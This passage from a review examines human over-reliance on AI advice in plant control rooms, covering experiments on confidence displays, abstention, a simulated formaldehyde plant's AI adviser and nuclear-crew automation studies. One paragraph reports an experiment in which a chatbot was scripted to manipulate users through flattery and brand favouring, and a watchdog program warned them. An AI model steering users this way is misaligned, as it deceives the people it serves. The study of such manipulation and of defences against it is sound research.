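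Many experiments on other kinds of display also include a forcing step. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided in stages, typically giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. Researchers do this to see whether the advice changes anyone's mind, but the results may understate over-reliance in a control room where the suggestion appears first.

### Confidence displays and graded alerts

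Buçinca and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure worked no better than the explanation alone, even though operators could use such a figure to decide which suggestions to check most carefully.

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed confidence figures to about half of 56 students in the ship simulation. Students who saw the figures followed 76.2% of the right advice to turn, compared with 74.5% for the others. For wrong advice, the rates were 60.6% and 51.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in commission errors.

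The figures were also not very informative, as a comparison with the aid's actual reliability shows.

| Scenarios requiring a turn | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult (12) | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The last column covers both groups of students. They relied on the aid less in difficult scenarios, perhaps because they noticed the difficulty or the aid's errors themselves. The aid was never wrong in easy scenarios and was wrong about four times in ten in difficult ones, but the confidence figures showed a smaller difference. More accurate figures might have helped more, so the experiment is weak evidence against confidence displays in general.

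A plant would have trouble producing better figures. To find out whether suggestions marked "90%" are right nine times out of ten, engineers have to compare many of them with what the faults turned out to be. With 100 confirmed faults, the margin of error is about six percentage points. A plant section with two faults a week would need a year to collect that many, and the vendor might have updated the model by then.

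Graded alerts show the AI's confidence as one of a few levels, much like the priorities of conventional alarms. For example, the anomaly detector described earlier could use its sensitive and strict thresholds at once, giving a strong alert above the strict threshold and a weak alert between the two.

| Per week | Strong alerts | Weak alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| False | 2.0 | 18.1 |
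| Share that are real | 44% | about 2% |

The strong alerts could interrupt the operator, while the weak ones would appear as small marks on the trend display. The system would then interrupt no more often than with the strict setting and still mark as many faults as with the sensitive one. However, only about one weak alert in 60 would be real, so operators would have little reason to look at them. A real fault with a weak mark might even get less attention than one with no mark, because operators could take the mark to mean that the fault can wait.

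### Splitting advice by source

Many AI systems combine several kinds of data into one verdict. For example, a plant's AI might judge a pump's condition from its vibration readings and maintenance history. If the display also showed the verdict based on each source alone, a conflict between them could alert the operator to look more closely.

Mishra and colleagues tested this idea in their used-car experiment. Half of the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw one verdict based on the photos and one based on the technical details.

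| | Right advice followed, overall verdict only | Right advice followed, split verdicts | Wrong advice followed, overall verdict only | Wrong advice followed, split verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | 69.8% | 74.7% | 58.1% | 64.2% |
| Sources agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Sources disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Splitting the advice made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. The effect came from the cars on which the two sources agreed. Disagreement, which was supposed to act as a warning, had practically no effect. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

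People's overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. It rose only because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. With these figures, the split display does more harm than good if following a wrong suggestion is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Even for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the limit would be about seven times. A forcing step has the opposite effect, because it leads people to reject more wrong advice but also some right advice.

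Ordinary instruments can also give false confirmation. At Texas City, the backup alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the false level reading. Two independent measurements that agree deserve more trust than one, but a display that splits one model's output can look like independent confirmation when it is not.

In a real plant, disagreement between sources may be a sign that the AI is wrong, and operators might learn this from experience, but Mishra's participants never found out whether they had been right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about reliability. This would remove the false reassurance, but they have not tested whether people would then catch more mistakes.

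### Withholding advice

An AI can also abstain, giving no advice when it is unsure or has little to add. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice they still get. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds.

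One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" in two of the first six decisions, chosen at random by a computer. This group was told in the instructions that the AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help. Both groups received advice in the last two decisions.

The effect depended on how expert people considered themselves.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
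|---|---|---|
| Later advice accepted, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Later advice accepted, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden out of 5, self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden out of 5, others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The self-rated experts were the roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest. Abstention seems to have kept them from losing interest. When their own first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. With abstention, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Only people's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention; their actual accuracy did not. For the other participants, the small drop in acceptance could be due to chance.

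Experienced operators probably resemble the self-rated experts, so a system that gives advice less often might keep their attention for longer. But all of the AI's advice in this experiment was right, so accepting more of it could not lead to a commission error. If some advice had been wrong, the same rise in acceptance might have led to more errors, but the experiment did not measure this. It also did not measure the effect of abstaining when advice is doubtful, as a real system would, instead of at random. That would remove some wrong suggestions before operators could follow them.

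It also displayed a message whenever the AI abstained. If a detector stays silent when its confidence is low, operators can't tell whether it has abstained or found nothing wrong. A message such as "Unusual pattern, no diagnosis" would reduce the number of doubtful diagnoses without suggesting that all is well.

### Timing and interruptions

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared warning people in advance with warning them when the problem arose. In their experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer users towards certain choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program, AI Watchdog, briefed some participants on such tactics beforehand and warned others when it detected one. Half of the participants with the program also had to write a reply.

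Without the program, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of need reduced this to 53.7%. The briefings did not reduce it significantly, which fits the AutoCAMS finding that many students still followed a wrong diagnosis after general warnings about an aid's errors. When people had to reply to the warnings given at the moment of need, they followed 63.0% of the recommendations. This did not differ significantly from 71.7% or 53.7%, so requiring a reply had no clear benefit. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment also can't show that it did harm.

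In a plant, the equivalent would be an independent program that checked a suggestion against other data, for example by comparing the flows into and out of a vessel, and warned the operator of a conflict. The experiment gives some support for this, but the recommendations it counted were all attempts to steer people, so it doesn't show whether the warnings would also have put them off good advice.

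Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people tended to disregard messages that interrupted another task, but disregarded far fewer when the same messages came at a quieter moment. They also cite evidence that people get used to repeated warnings, and that varying the warnings' appearance slows this down. Both findings concern security messages on ordinary computers, but an operator interrupted halfway through switching a valve to manual also has to do two things at once.

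This suggests holding back less urgent suggestions until the operator has finished an action. How long the system can wait depends on the plant. A 30-second delay matters little if a trip is 12 minutes away, but it uses up a quarter of the remaining time if the trip is two minutes away. Suggestions about efficiency setpoints could nearly always wait.

### What carries over to a control room

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested people without special expertise. Participants in the experiments on mazes, meals and cars also had only one task, and most could take as long as they liked. Control room operators know their plant, divide their attention among many tasks and sometimes have to act within minutes.

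Time is the most obvious difference. In an alarm flood of ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has 60 seconds for each alarm and needs about 49 seconds to deal with it. A ten-second forcing step for every alarm would use almost all of the remaining time. A 30-second wait would put the operator behind, unless the operator could work on something else during it. In steady running, with one alarm every ten minutes, the same step would take less than 2% of the operator's time.

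But a forcing step applies to suggestions, and there may be far fewer suggestions than alarms. If an AI attributes 20 alarms to one failed pump, a ten-second check of that diagnosis adds half a second per alarm. Grouping alarms this way could save at least as much time as the check takes. If every alarm came with its own suggestion and question, operators would probably click through the questions without thinking.

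Expertise could change the results in either direction. Asking for a diagnosis first takes more of an operator's time than it takes of someone choosing an ingredient, because diagnosing a fault may take several minutes. But the operator's own diagnosis is also more useful, and a conflict between it and the AI's would be a stronger sign that something is wrong. The percentages from these experiments, and the exact balance between gains and losses, should therefore not be applied to operators.

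People in the maze experiments relied less on wrong advice when correct answers paid better, and an operator has much more to lose than a small bonus. But the AIs in these experiments were wrong 20% or 25% of the time. If a plant's AI is wrong once in a hundred suggestions, each check is much less likely to find an error, which weakens the incentive to check.

The finding that explanations help when they make checking easier probably also applies to plant operators, because people tend to skip checks that take effort, and time pressure and competing tasks make that more likely. An operator in an upset is even less likely than an online participant to work through a long explanation, but may still have time to compare one predicted reading with the actual one.

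The tendency to treat agreement as confirmation may well carry over too. An operator who knows that two verdicts depend on the same sensor can discount their agreement, but one under pressure may not consider where the verdicts came from.

In several different tasks, satisfaction and trust were poor indicators of how well people caught mistakes. People who liked the meal-planning system more did worse when it was wrong, and participants in the writing experiment missed the most errors after the question they preferred. In the first ship experiment, differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed the aid. These mismatches don't seem to depend on people having unlimited time or lacking expertise.

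## AI suggestions in a simulated chemical plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant, a setting closer to a control room than those of the experiments on explanations and forcing steps. Two further papers analyse the same experiment. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) adds eye tracking, and *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examines the simulator's logs.

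### The plant and its faults

The simulated plant, whose methanol tank served as an example earlier, makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. Some of its 80 alarms are deliberately irrelevant, to imitate the nuisance alarms of real plants. The right-hand screen shows the alarms, the procedures, a graph of production and, for one group, a box with the adviser's suggestions. The box blinks whenever the suggestion changes, and participants click to acknowledge the advice before following it.

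Each participant dealt with three faults, always in the same order, starting with the two tank faults described earlier:

- Controller fault: the tank's automatic pressure control fails.
- Supply fault: the main nitrogen supply fails, and the operator has to slow the pump for the two minutes that the backup takes to start.
- Cooling fault: a cooling-water controller fails and an alarm flood begins. Manual control doesn't solve the problem, so the operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone out into the plant. Until the session ends after 18 minutes, the operator must keep the reactor from overheating.

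Of the 48 participants, 23 worked without the adviser and 25 with it. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. According to Amazu and colleagues, they prepared by watching a five-minute video and training for 30 to 45 minutes. Both groups had colour-coded alarms and on-screen procedures, so their displays differed only in the suggestion box.

### How the adviser works

The adviser combines two models. The main one, a dynamic influence diagram, diagnoses the fault and selects the actions. It is a network of probabilities that also includes the operator's possible actions and how bad each outcome would be. The researchers built it largely from the physical equations of the process. A second model, trained by trial and error, supplies exact values.

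The controller fault shows how this works. In automatic mode, the nitrogen flow is normally 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour. When the fault begins, the control is still set to automatic but the flow is much lower. Either reading could be normal by itself, but the combination is very unlikely. The diagram measures this conflict as

conflict = log [ *P*(automatic on) × *P*(low flow) / *P*(automatic on and low flow) ]

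A conflict above zero indicates an anomaly. Suppose the control is on automatic 90% of the time, the flow is low 5% of the time, and both are true only 0.1% of the time. The ratio is then 45, and the conflict, its natural logarithm, is about 3.8. The diagram then tests possible faults by adding each to the evidence. A failed controller would explain a low flow in automatic mode, so it brings the conflict below zero and becomes the diagnosis.

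Next, the diagram forecasts the tank pressure for the coming ten minutes, one minute at a time. It uses the gas law

*P* = *m* *R* *T* / (*M* *V*)

where *m* is the mass of nitrogen above the liquid, *V* the volume it fills, *T* its temperature, *M* its molar mass and *R* the gas constant. As the pump draws off methanol, the volume grows. If no nitrogen comes in, a volume 1% larger means a pressure 1% lower, a drop of about 1,000 pascals. The pressure range that the model treats as safe from explosion is only 1,400 pascals wide, so the operator can't wait long.

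The diagram then compares the possible actions by their expected utility,

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h*) × *U*(*a*, *h*)

which adds up the value *U* of each outcome *h* of an action *a*, weighted by its probability. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about a million dollars. If staying in automatic mode carried a 20% risk of a loss that large, its expected cost would be $200,000. If a manual flow in some range cut the risk to 1%, its expected cost would be $10,000, and the diagram would recommend that range. (These risks are invented.) In the experiment, it recommended switching off automatic mode and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

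The diagram can only recommend a range because it divides each variable into intervals. Finer intervals would make its probability tables too large to compute in time. A controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore proposes an exact value. It learned by trying out actions, with the reward

*r* = −Σ | *y* − *y*ₛₚ |

which falls as the process variables *y* move away from their setpoints *y*ₛₚ. There are separate controllers for different abnormal situations, and the diagram activates the one that fits its diagnosis. For the nitrogen flow, the controller proposed 5.6. Since that is between 4 and 7, the adviser displayed it. If the controller had proposed 7.5, participants would have seen only the range.

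This check guards against a strange value from the learned controller, which is hard to inspect, but not against a wrong diagnosis, because the range depends on the same diagnosis. For example, the supply fault at first looks just like the controller fault, so the diagram diagnoses a controller fault. Ten seconds later the flow is still low, which creates a new conflict, and the diagram changes its diagnosis to a failed supply. The wrong diagnosis lasts only a few seconds, and none of the papers reports whether any participant acted on it. In a slower process, it might take much longer for the readings to contradict a wrong diagnosis.

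The adviser's task was also easier than it would be in a real plant, because it only had to recognise faults that its designers knew would occur. Modelling the whole process would have taken too much work, so the researchers modelled the tank for the two nitrogen faults and built a smaller, separate model for the cooling fault.

### What the advice leaves out

The adviser reduces the six-step standard procedure for low tank pressure to the actions needed now. For the controller fault, it shows which control failed, the possible consequences, and instructions to switch the nitrogen to manual and set the flow to 5.6. The instructions change with the state of the plant. In the supply fault, for example, the adviser recommends returning the pump to automatic once the pressure has recovered.

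Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe the advice as a supplement to the procedures, which participants could still open. But the advice leaves out the steps in which operators look for the cause and confirm that their action has worked, so a participant who followed only the suggestion box would have skipped the steps most likely to reveal a wrong diagnosis.

The adviser could also detect a fault before the first alarm, while the other group had to notice the problem unaided or wait for the alarm. The comparison therefore tests an earlier warning, a diagnosis, shorter instructions and an exact value together, and cannot show whether shorter instructions alone would help.

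### Faster action, similar outcomes

The log analysis by Amazu and colleagues confirms that the reaction times are in seconds from the start of the fault. They measure how long participants took to switch the affected control to manual. For the two nitrogen faults, the researchers also measured the time taken to complete the key action, which was the last adjustment of the nitrogen valve in the controller fault and the switch to the backup in the supply fault. The means below are for 21 participants in each group.

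| | Without adviser | With adviser | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction, controller fault | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Reaction, supply fault | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Reaction, cooling fault | 190 s | 117 s | No |
| Key action, controller fault | 339 s | 259 s | No |
| Key action, supply fault | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |

Participants with the adviser reacted about three minutes sooner to both nitrogen faults. Some of this gain must come from the early warning, because participants without the adviser had to wait for the alarm. The gain also varied between people. In the controller fault, the standard deviation of the adviser group's reaction times was 131 seconds, which was more than their mean, so some participants reacted much later than average.

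In the controller fault, participants with the adviser lost much of their advantage before the final valve adjustment. They made that adjustment two and a half minutes after switching to manual, compared with about a minute for participants without the adviser. They may have kept adjusting the valve as the recommended value changed.

The cooling fault was the hardest, and the adviser made no significant difference to reaction times there. The papers also report a "response time", which Amazu and colleagues define for this fault as how long participants kept the reactor temperature under control, so longer is better. The adviser group did worse on this measure, at 680 seconds compared with 788 without the adviser, although the difference could be due to chance.

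The adviser may have helped less partly because controlling the reactor temperature required constant, abrupt changes. Abbas and colleagues found that participants followed the recommended values less precisely and took longer to act during the alarm flood than in the easier scenarios. An exact value is of little use if it changes before the operator has entered it, and each change made the box blink again.

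Acting sooner did not clearly lead to better outcomes. Abbas and colleagues found that the consequences for the plant, averaged over the scenarios, were nearly the same in both groups. In the log analysis, consequences were less severe with the adviser in the supply fault, but failure rates did not differ significantly in any of the three faults. Nearly everyone handled the controller fault successfully, which left little room for improvement. Abbas and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with the adviser, but they graded this by recovery time for the nitrogen faults, so it mostly measures speed.

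Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate how likely participants were to succeed in the cooling fault. These estimates include two more groups from the study, who used paper procedures.

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, alarms without priorities | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 36% | 43% |
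| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms and adviser | 31% | 45% |

The two models give conflicting results on whether the adviser helped. In the first, the adviser group does five percentage points worse than the group with the same display and no adviser, a difference of about one person in a group of 21. In the second, the adviser group ranks highest, but this model treats the groups as steps on a scale from one to four, which favours a steady rise from the first group to the last. Neither estimate is good evidence for or against the adviser.

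Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using such advisers mainly when time pressure keeps operators from working through the standard procedures. That seems sensible, but the benefit was least clear in the cooling fault, the scenario most like that situation.

### Workload

Participants with the adviser reported significantly less frustration on the NASA-TLX questionnaire than the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or their own performance, or in the overall index. Mietkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload.

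They base this on the frustration scores and on heart rate, which smartwatches recorded for 31 of the participants. Heart rate was lower with the adviser, but the difference was borderline in one statistical test and not significant in another, and the researchers didn't adjust for individual differences. In the analysis by Abbas and colleagues, skin conductance and temperature were higher with the adviser, which may be a sign of more stress. The experiment supports the claim that people found the task less frustrating with advice, but it doesn't show that the task took less effort overall.

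### Awareness of the plant

Participants with the adviser scored significantly lower on the SPAM questions, which measure situation awareness. Participants' ratings of their own awareness on the SART questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased, but their results show a decrease.

The way the researchers scored the SPAM questions makes this result less certain. They rated each spoken answer from 1 to 5, and they must have known which group the participant was in. The first two questions also differed between the groups, since the researchers asked participants with the adviser about its suggestion, so a lower score on those questions doesn't necessarily mean lower awareness.

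The third question, about what would change in the plant after the operator's action, was the same for everyone, and the adviser group scored significantly lower on it too. This is the experiment's best evidence that people who followed the advice understood the plant less well. It fits Bainbridge's concern that operators who act on advice get no practice in thinking the problem through.

Timing could explain part of the difference, because the two groups were answering at different stages of the problem. The first question usually came in the sixth minute, about five minutes after the fault began. On average, participants without the adviser had only just started to act on the nitrogen faults by then, while those with it had acted several minutes earlier.

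Within the adviser group, participants who acknowledged more of the advice and followed its values more closely scored higher on the SPAM questions. Anyone who had read the suggestion carefully could answer two of the three questions well, so the higher scores may not mean that following the adviser improves awareness.

### Where participants looked

Eye tracking showed that participants with the adviser concentrated on the suggestion box, the recommended value and the control they had to adjust, and looked less at the procedures. Their eyes rested longer on each point and made smaller, slower movements, and their pupils were smaller. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as more focused and deliberate processing, but note that participants may have found the task less demanding or less engaging. The eye data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

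The logs, a more direct measure of checking, show that participants with the adviser opened fewer procedures in the controller fault. The difference was not significant in the other two faults, and the number of plant displays opened did not differ significantly in any fault. Participants seem to have read the advice in place of some procedures, but there is no clear sign that they looked at the plant less. They also needed the plant displays to operate the valves, so the logs can't show how many openings were checks.

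Participants who opened more plant displays were less likely to fail, according to a logistic regression by Amazu and colleagues that controlled for the type of fault, the number of alarms and several other factors. This is only a correlation: checking more displays may have helped, or better participants may simply explore more. The correlation is still a reason to be wary of a display that makes opening the others seem unnecessary.

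Abbas and colleagues describe some participants who relied on the AI adviser alone, some who relied on the written procedures, and some who compared the two. Participants with more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures. One participant who preferred the procedures failed but still gave the AI a high trust score, perhaps because they felt that following it would have worked better.

The exact value appears to have increased participants' trust in the AI. Those who rated it as important, or said that it made them trust the AI more, also reacted faster. A figure such as 5.6 looks more authoritative than a range from 4 to 7, even though the influence diagram accepted the whole range. This doesn't mean the extra trust was deserved, since participants had no chance to find the AI wrong.

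### No test of wrong advice

None of the papers describes a trial in which the researchers made the adviser give wrong advice or fail to report a fault, so the experiment can't measure how often the adviser would have led people into commission or omission errors. The AutoCAMS experiments could measure these errors because their researchers planned the aid's failures.

Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended values as optimal and measured each participant's error as the difference between their settings and those values. This was reasonable in the simulation, because the values did bring the plant back to normal. In a plant where the adviser can be wrong, an operator who accepted bad advice would score better on this measure than one who rejected it.

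The results thus show only what people gain when advice is right, which is mainly time in the two easier faults. The lower SPAM scores suggest that wrong advice could do harm, since an operator who can't predict the effect of an action is less likely to notice that it is the wrong action. The size of that harm is unknown. It might be small if participants would have noticed a growing conflict between the advice and the readings, or large if they had stopped comparing them.

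One more trial could have tested this. In the supply fault, the adviser could have kept its initial diagnosis instead of correcting it after ten seconds. It would then have told participants to open a valve with no nitrogen behind it, and the logs would have recorded how long they kept trying before they looked for another cause.

### Support that adapts to the operator

Abbas and colleagues also used the logs to predict which participants would fail, so that a future system could give more help to those who need it. They used a hidden Markov model, which represents a process as always being in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Every second, the model updated its estimate of the current state using process readings, alarms and the participant's actions, such as opening procedures or changing a control to manual.

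During the cooling fault, one of the model's three states appeared in sessions that ended in failure, often well before the failure, but not in successful sessions. Abbas and colleagues report that it predicted failure with 95.8% accuracy. They don't describe testing the model on participants whose data wasn't used to build it, so the accuracy could be considerably lower for new people or other faults.

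They propose that the system could use such predictions to warn the operator of likely consequences, suggest another action, alert a supervisor, or ask permission to take over a control that needs faster adjustments than a person can make. They also raise the ethical question of whether supervisors should see information about an operator's state. The experiment tested none of these responses. Participants saw the same kind of advice however well they were coping, and the predictions came from a later analysis.

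In their log analysis, Amazu and colleagues tested their predictions more thoroughly by repeatedly building models on part of the data and testing them on the rest. Their better model was right 89.5% of the time. A model that always predicted success would have been right about 72% of the time, because about 28% of the sessions ended in failure. The better model detected 78% of the failures, and about one in six of its failure predictions was wrong.

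The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by the type of fault. But the researchers counted alarms over the whole session, including any that followed a mistake, so this result partly reflects failures that had already happened. To be useful in a control room, a model would have to predict failures from the first few minutes alone.

In these sessions, reaction time did not help predict failure in either of their models. This matters for the main experiment because a shorter reaction time was the adviser's largest benefit. Acting quickly may still be important when a trip is only minutes away.

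Adaptive support could also make over-reliance worse. An operator the system flags as likely to fail is probably overloaded, and so has little capacity to check a proposed takeover. The model was also trained only on sessions in which the advice was right, and in those sessions people who accepted it quickly tended to recover the plant quickly. It might therefore classify an operator who promptly accepts a wrong suggestion as doing well. Detecting this would require data from sessions in which the advice was wrong.

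### Related experiments

An older experiment on a nuclear plant found clearer benefits. As Abbas and colleagues describe it, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) trained 32 graduate students to act as operators and gave them a system for finding the right procedure in an abnormal situation. The system matched the plant's symptoms against a database and filtered out irrelevant information. It reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, raised decision accuracy by 18%, and lowered mental workload.

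That system helped people choose a procedure, whereas the formaldehyde adviser also condensed the procedure into a few actions. Leaving the full procedure in place may give people more chances to notice a wrong choice, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, Hsieh's team did not measure situation awareness. Students acted faster with computer support in both experiments. The results differed on whether support reduced errors and overall workload, and the tasks were too different to say why.

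The formaldehyde study also tested a simpler form of help, assigning priorities to alarms. In the groups with paper procedures, participants with colour-coded priorities failed less often in the cooling fault than those whose alarms all appeared in white. Of the nine comparisons of error rates between the study's groups, only this one was statistically significant. Nine independent comparisons have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result even when there are no real differences, so the result needs repeating. Amazu and colleagues describe an alarm design experiment by Simonson and colleagues (2022) as one of only a few such studies.

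If the effect of priorities is real, an operator in an alarm flood may benefit more from knowing which alarm to deal with first than from being told the exact setting for one valve. Priorities also leave the diagnosis to the operator, so the plant doesn't have to worry about operators accepting a wrong diagnosis from the AI.

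## Simulator studies with professional operators

The students in the formaldehyde plant and in most of the laboratory experiments may have relied on an aid because they knew too little to do without it. The research behind the lumberjack effect has the same weakness. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, reports that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. Drawing on two decades of simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the effect applies to professionals.

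Jamieson and Skraaning argue that even those four studies give the trade-off little support. In three of them, with military personnel or air traffic controllers, situation awareness did not change significantly as automation increased. But two of the three were very small, one with six participants and the other with three per condition, so they could have missed all but the largest effects. The fourth, with pilots in simulated icing, did find the trade-off when the aid was wrong, but Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison includes only the pilots' performance in routine conditions.

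### Nuclear crews with automated procedures

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed a more direct test, an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which models the whole plant. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief valves. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from fully manual to a version in which the system did much of the work.

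In every scenario, one relief valve stuck open. The plant was then not in the state the next step required, so the system could not continue. The best response was to close the block valve to isolate the stuck valve. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown opened the relief valves again. If the crew did not close the block valve quickly, the plant cooled too fast and lost coolant.

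| Measure | Result with more automation |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness, from a questionnaire after the scenario | Better |
| Response to the stuck valve | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Operators' ratings of their cooperation with the automation | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of how far they had lost touch with the task | Worse |

The lumberjack model predicts that more automation will lower operators' workload and awareness and worsen their response when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning found none of these effects and concluded that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

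The data probably come from a 2002 experiment, because Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) give matching figures for one in their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The crews would therefore have used a procedure system that predates today's AI advisers by two decades.

### How far the experiment refutes the trade-off

Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, raised five objections. The most important is that a valve failed here while the aid worked as designed. The lumberjack effect is about people whose aid itself fails, for instance by suggesting a wrong step or missing a critical state. A more capable aid might well help people deal with a failed valve.

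Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusions. They returned to the question of what counts as a failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). There they argue that very narrow and very broad definitions both make it harder to predict how people will respond, and use three aviation incidents to show what a narrow definition excludes. They distinguish three groups of failures:

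- Elementary failures, in which the automation itself breaks down, for example through a programming error or a loss of power.
- Systemic failures, in which the automation may work as designed but something it depends on, such as a sensor, does not.
- Breakdowns in interaction, in which the automation misleads its users, for example by entering a mode they don't know about.

This broader definition makes sense for AI suggestions. At Texas City, a forecast based on the faulty level transmitter would have been a systemic failure, and correctly working software would not have helped the operator. The stuck valve also counts as a failure under this definition, because it kept the procedure system from working as intended.

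The experiment can't show whether professionals would catch wrong advice, because the crews never received a wrong instruction. When the system stopped, that alone gave them a reason to look for a problem. A wrong diagnosis gives no such reason, because it looks just like a right one.

In fifteen commentaries on the 2024 article, no one defended the usual laboratory practice of making automation fail suddenly and without explanation. This weakness also affects the evidence for the trade-off. In a plant, an AI may be reliable in steady running but poor during startups, and experienced operators could learn to check it more closely then. Participants who encounter failures at random cannot learn such a pattern, so laboratory experiments may underestimate what professionals can do.

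Another objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged, so it tested only half of the trade-off. A related experiment in the slides did measure it, and found that people worked more efficiently with automated procedures, with no significant change in awareness, workload or how they handled failures. However, most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, although a table in the slides lists them as operators. Participants worked alone and could ignore the procedure system, and the reported statistics imply that there were only six participants.

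The better awareness scores are weaker evidence than they seem. After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Such knowledge can't easily explain the trend, because the same crews worked at every degree of automation, but the first objection still holds. The scores suggest that operators knew afterwards which readings mattered, not that they had followed those readings at the time.

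Eight crews is also a very small sample. In a simple comparison of two conditions, it gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.15 times its standard deviation across crews. An effect half that size would be missed about 70% of the time. The researchers later added data from two more scenarios, which made the test much more powerful, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. This answers much of the objection, although they could still have missed a small effect.

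The last objection is that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, the degree of automation accounted for about 41% of the variation in ratings of cooperation, leaving aside differences between people, and about 20% of the variation in ratings of lost touch. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because operators may have disliked the automation only because it was unfamiliar, but Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight.

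The ratings are evidence that professionals found the automation harder to work with. But self-ratings were a poor guide to performance in several laboratory experiments, and there is no reason to trust them more here. They also don't measure complacency, because an operator who feels out of touch has noticed the problem and may check more to compensate.

Another weakness of the design is that the same kind of fault occurred in all four scenarios, so the crews had reason to expect it after the first one. In the AutoCAMS experiments, one missed fault was enough to make most students notice the next. Some of the nuclear crews still failed to find the solution, so the task did not become trivial.

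The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that more automation always makes professionals worse at handling plant faults. An exploratory study from 2009, also in the slides, provides similar evidence. Automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. Experts judged that operators had probably lost track of the process in 17 cases and had not in 127. After examining the 17 cases more closely, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But that study did not compare different degrees of automation, and neither study tested wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues seem right to consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to real work.

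Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the degree of automation means much outside the laboratory. In a 1998 experiment, experts had classified six nuclear scenarios by how automated they were. When the two researchers tried to check these classifications against counts of automatic and manual actions, they found they could justify almost any classification. In their 2018 article, they report that several airlines gave up strict levels of automation because pilots combine the autopilot's functions in many ways. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, nobody in the audience said they found the concept useful.

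This criticism is fair for whole plants, where hundreds of devices operate at once. It matters less for a single suggestion, because a designer can see whether the operator opens the nitrogen valve by hand or clicks to approve.

### Showing crews what the automation is doing

Transparency has produced clearer benefits for professionals, at least for simple automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automatic devices that each control a small part of the plant. These devices regulate a variable, keep it within limits, block dangerous actions, or switch groups of components on and off in a fixed order. Seeing this activity appeared to improve the crews' performance.

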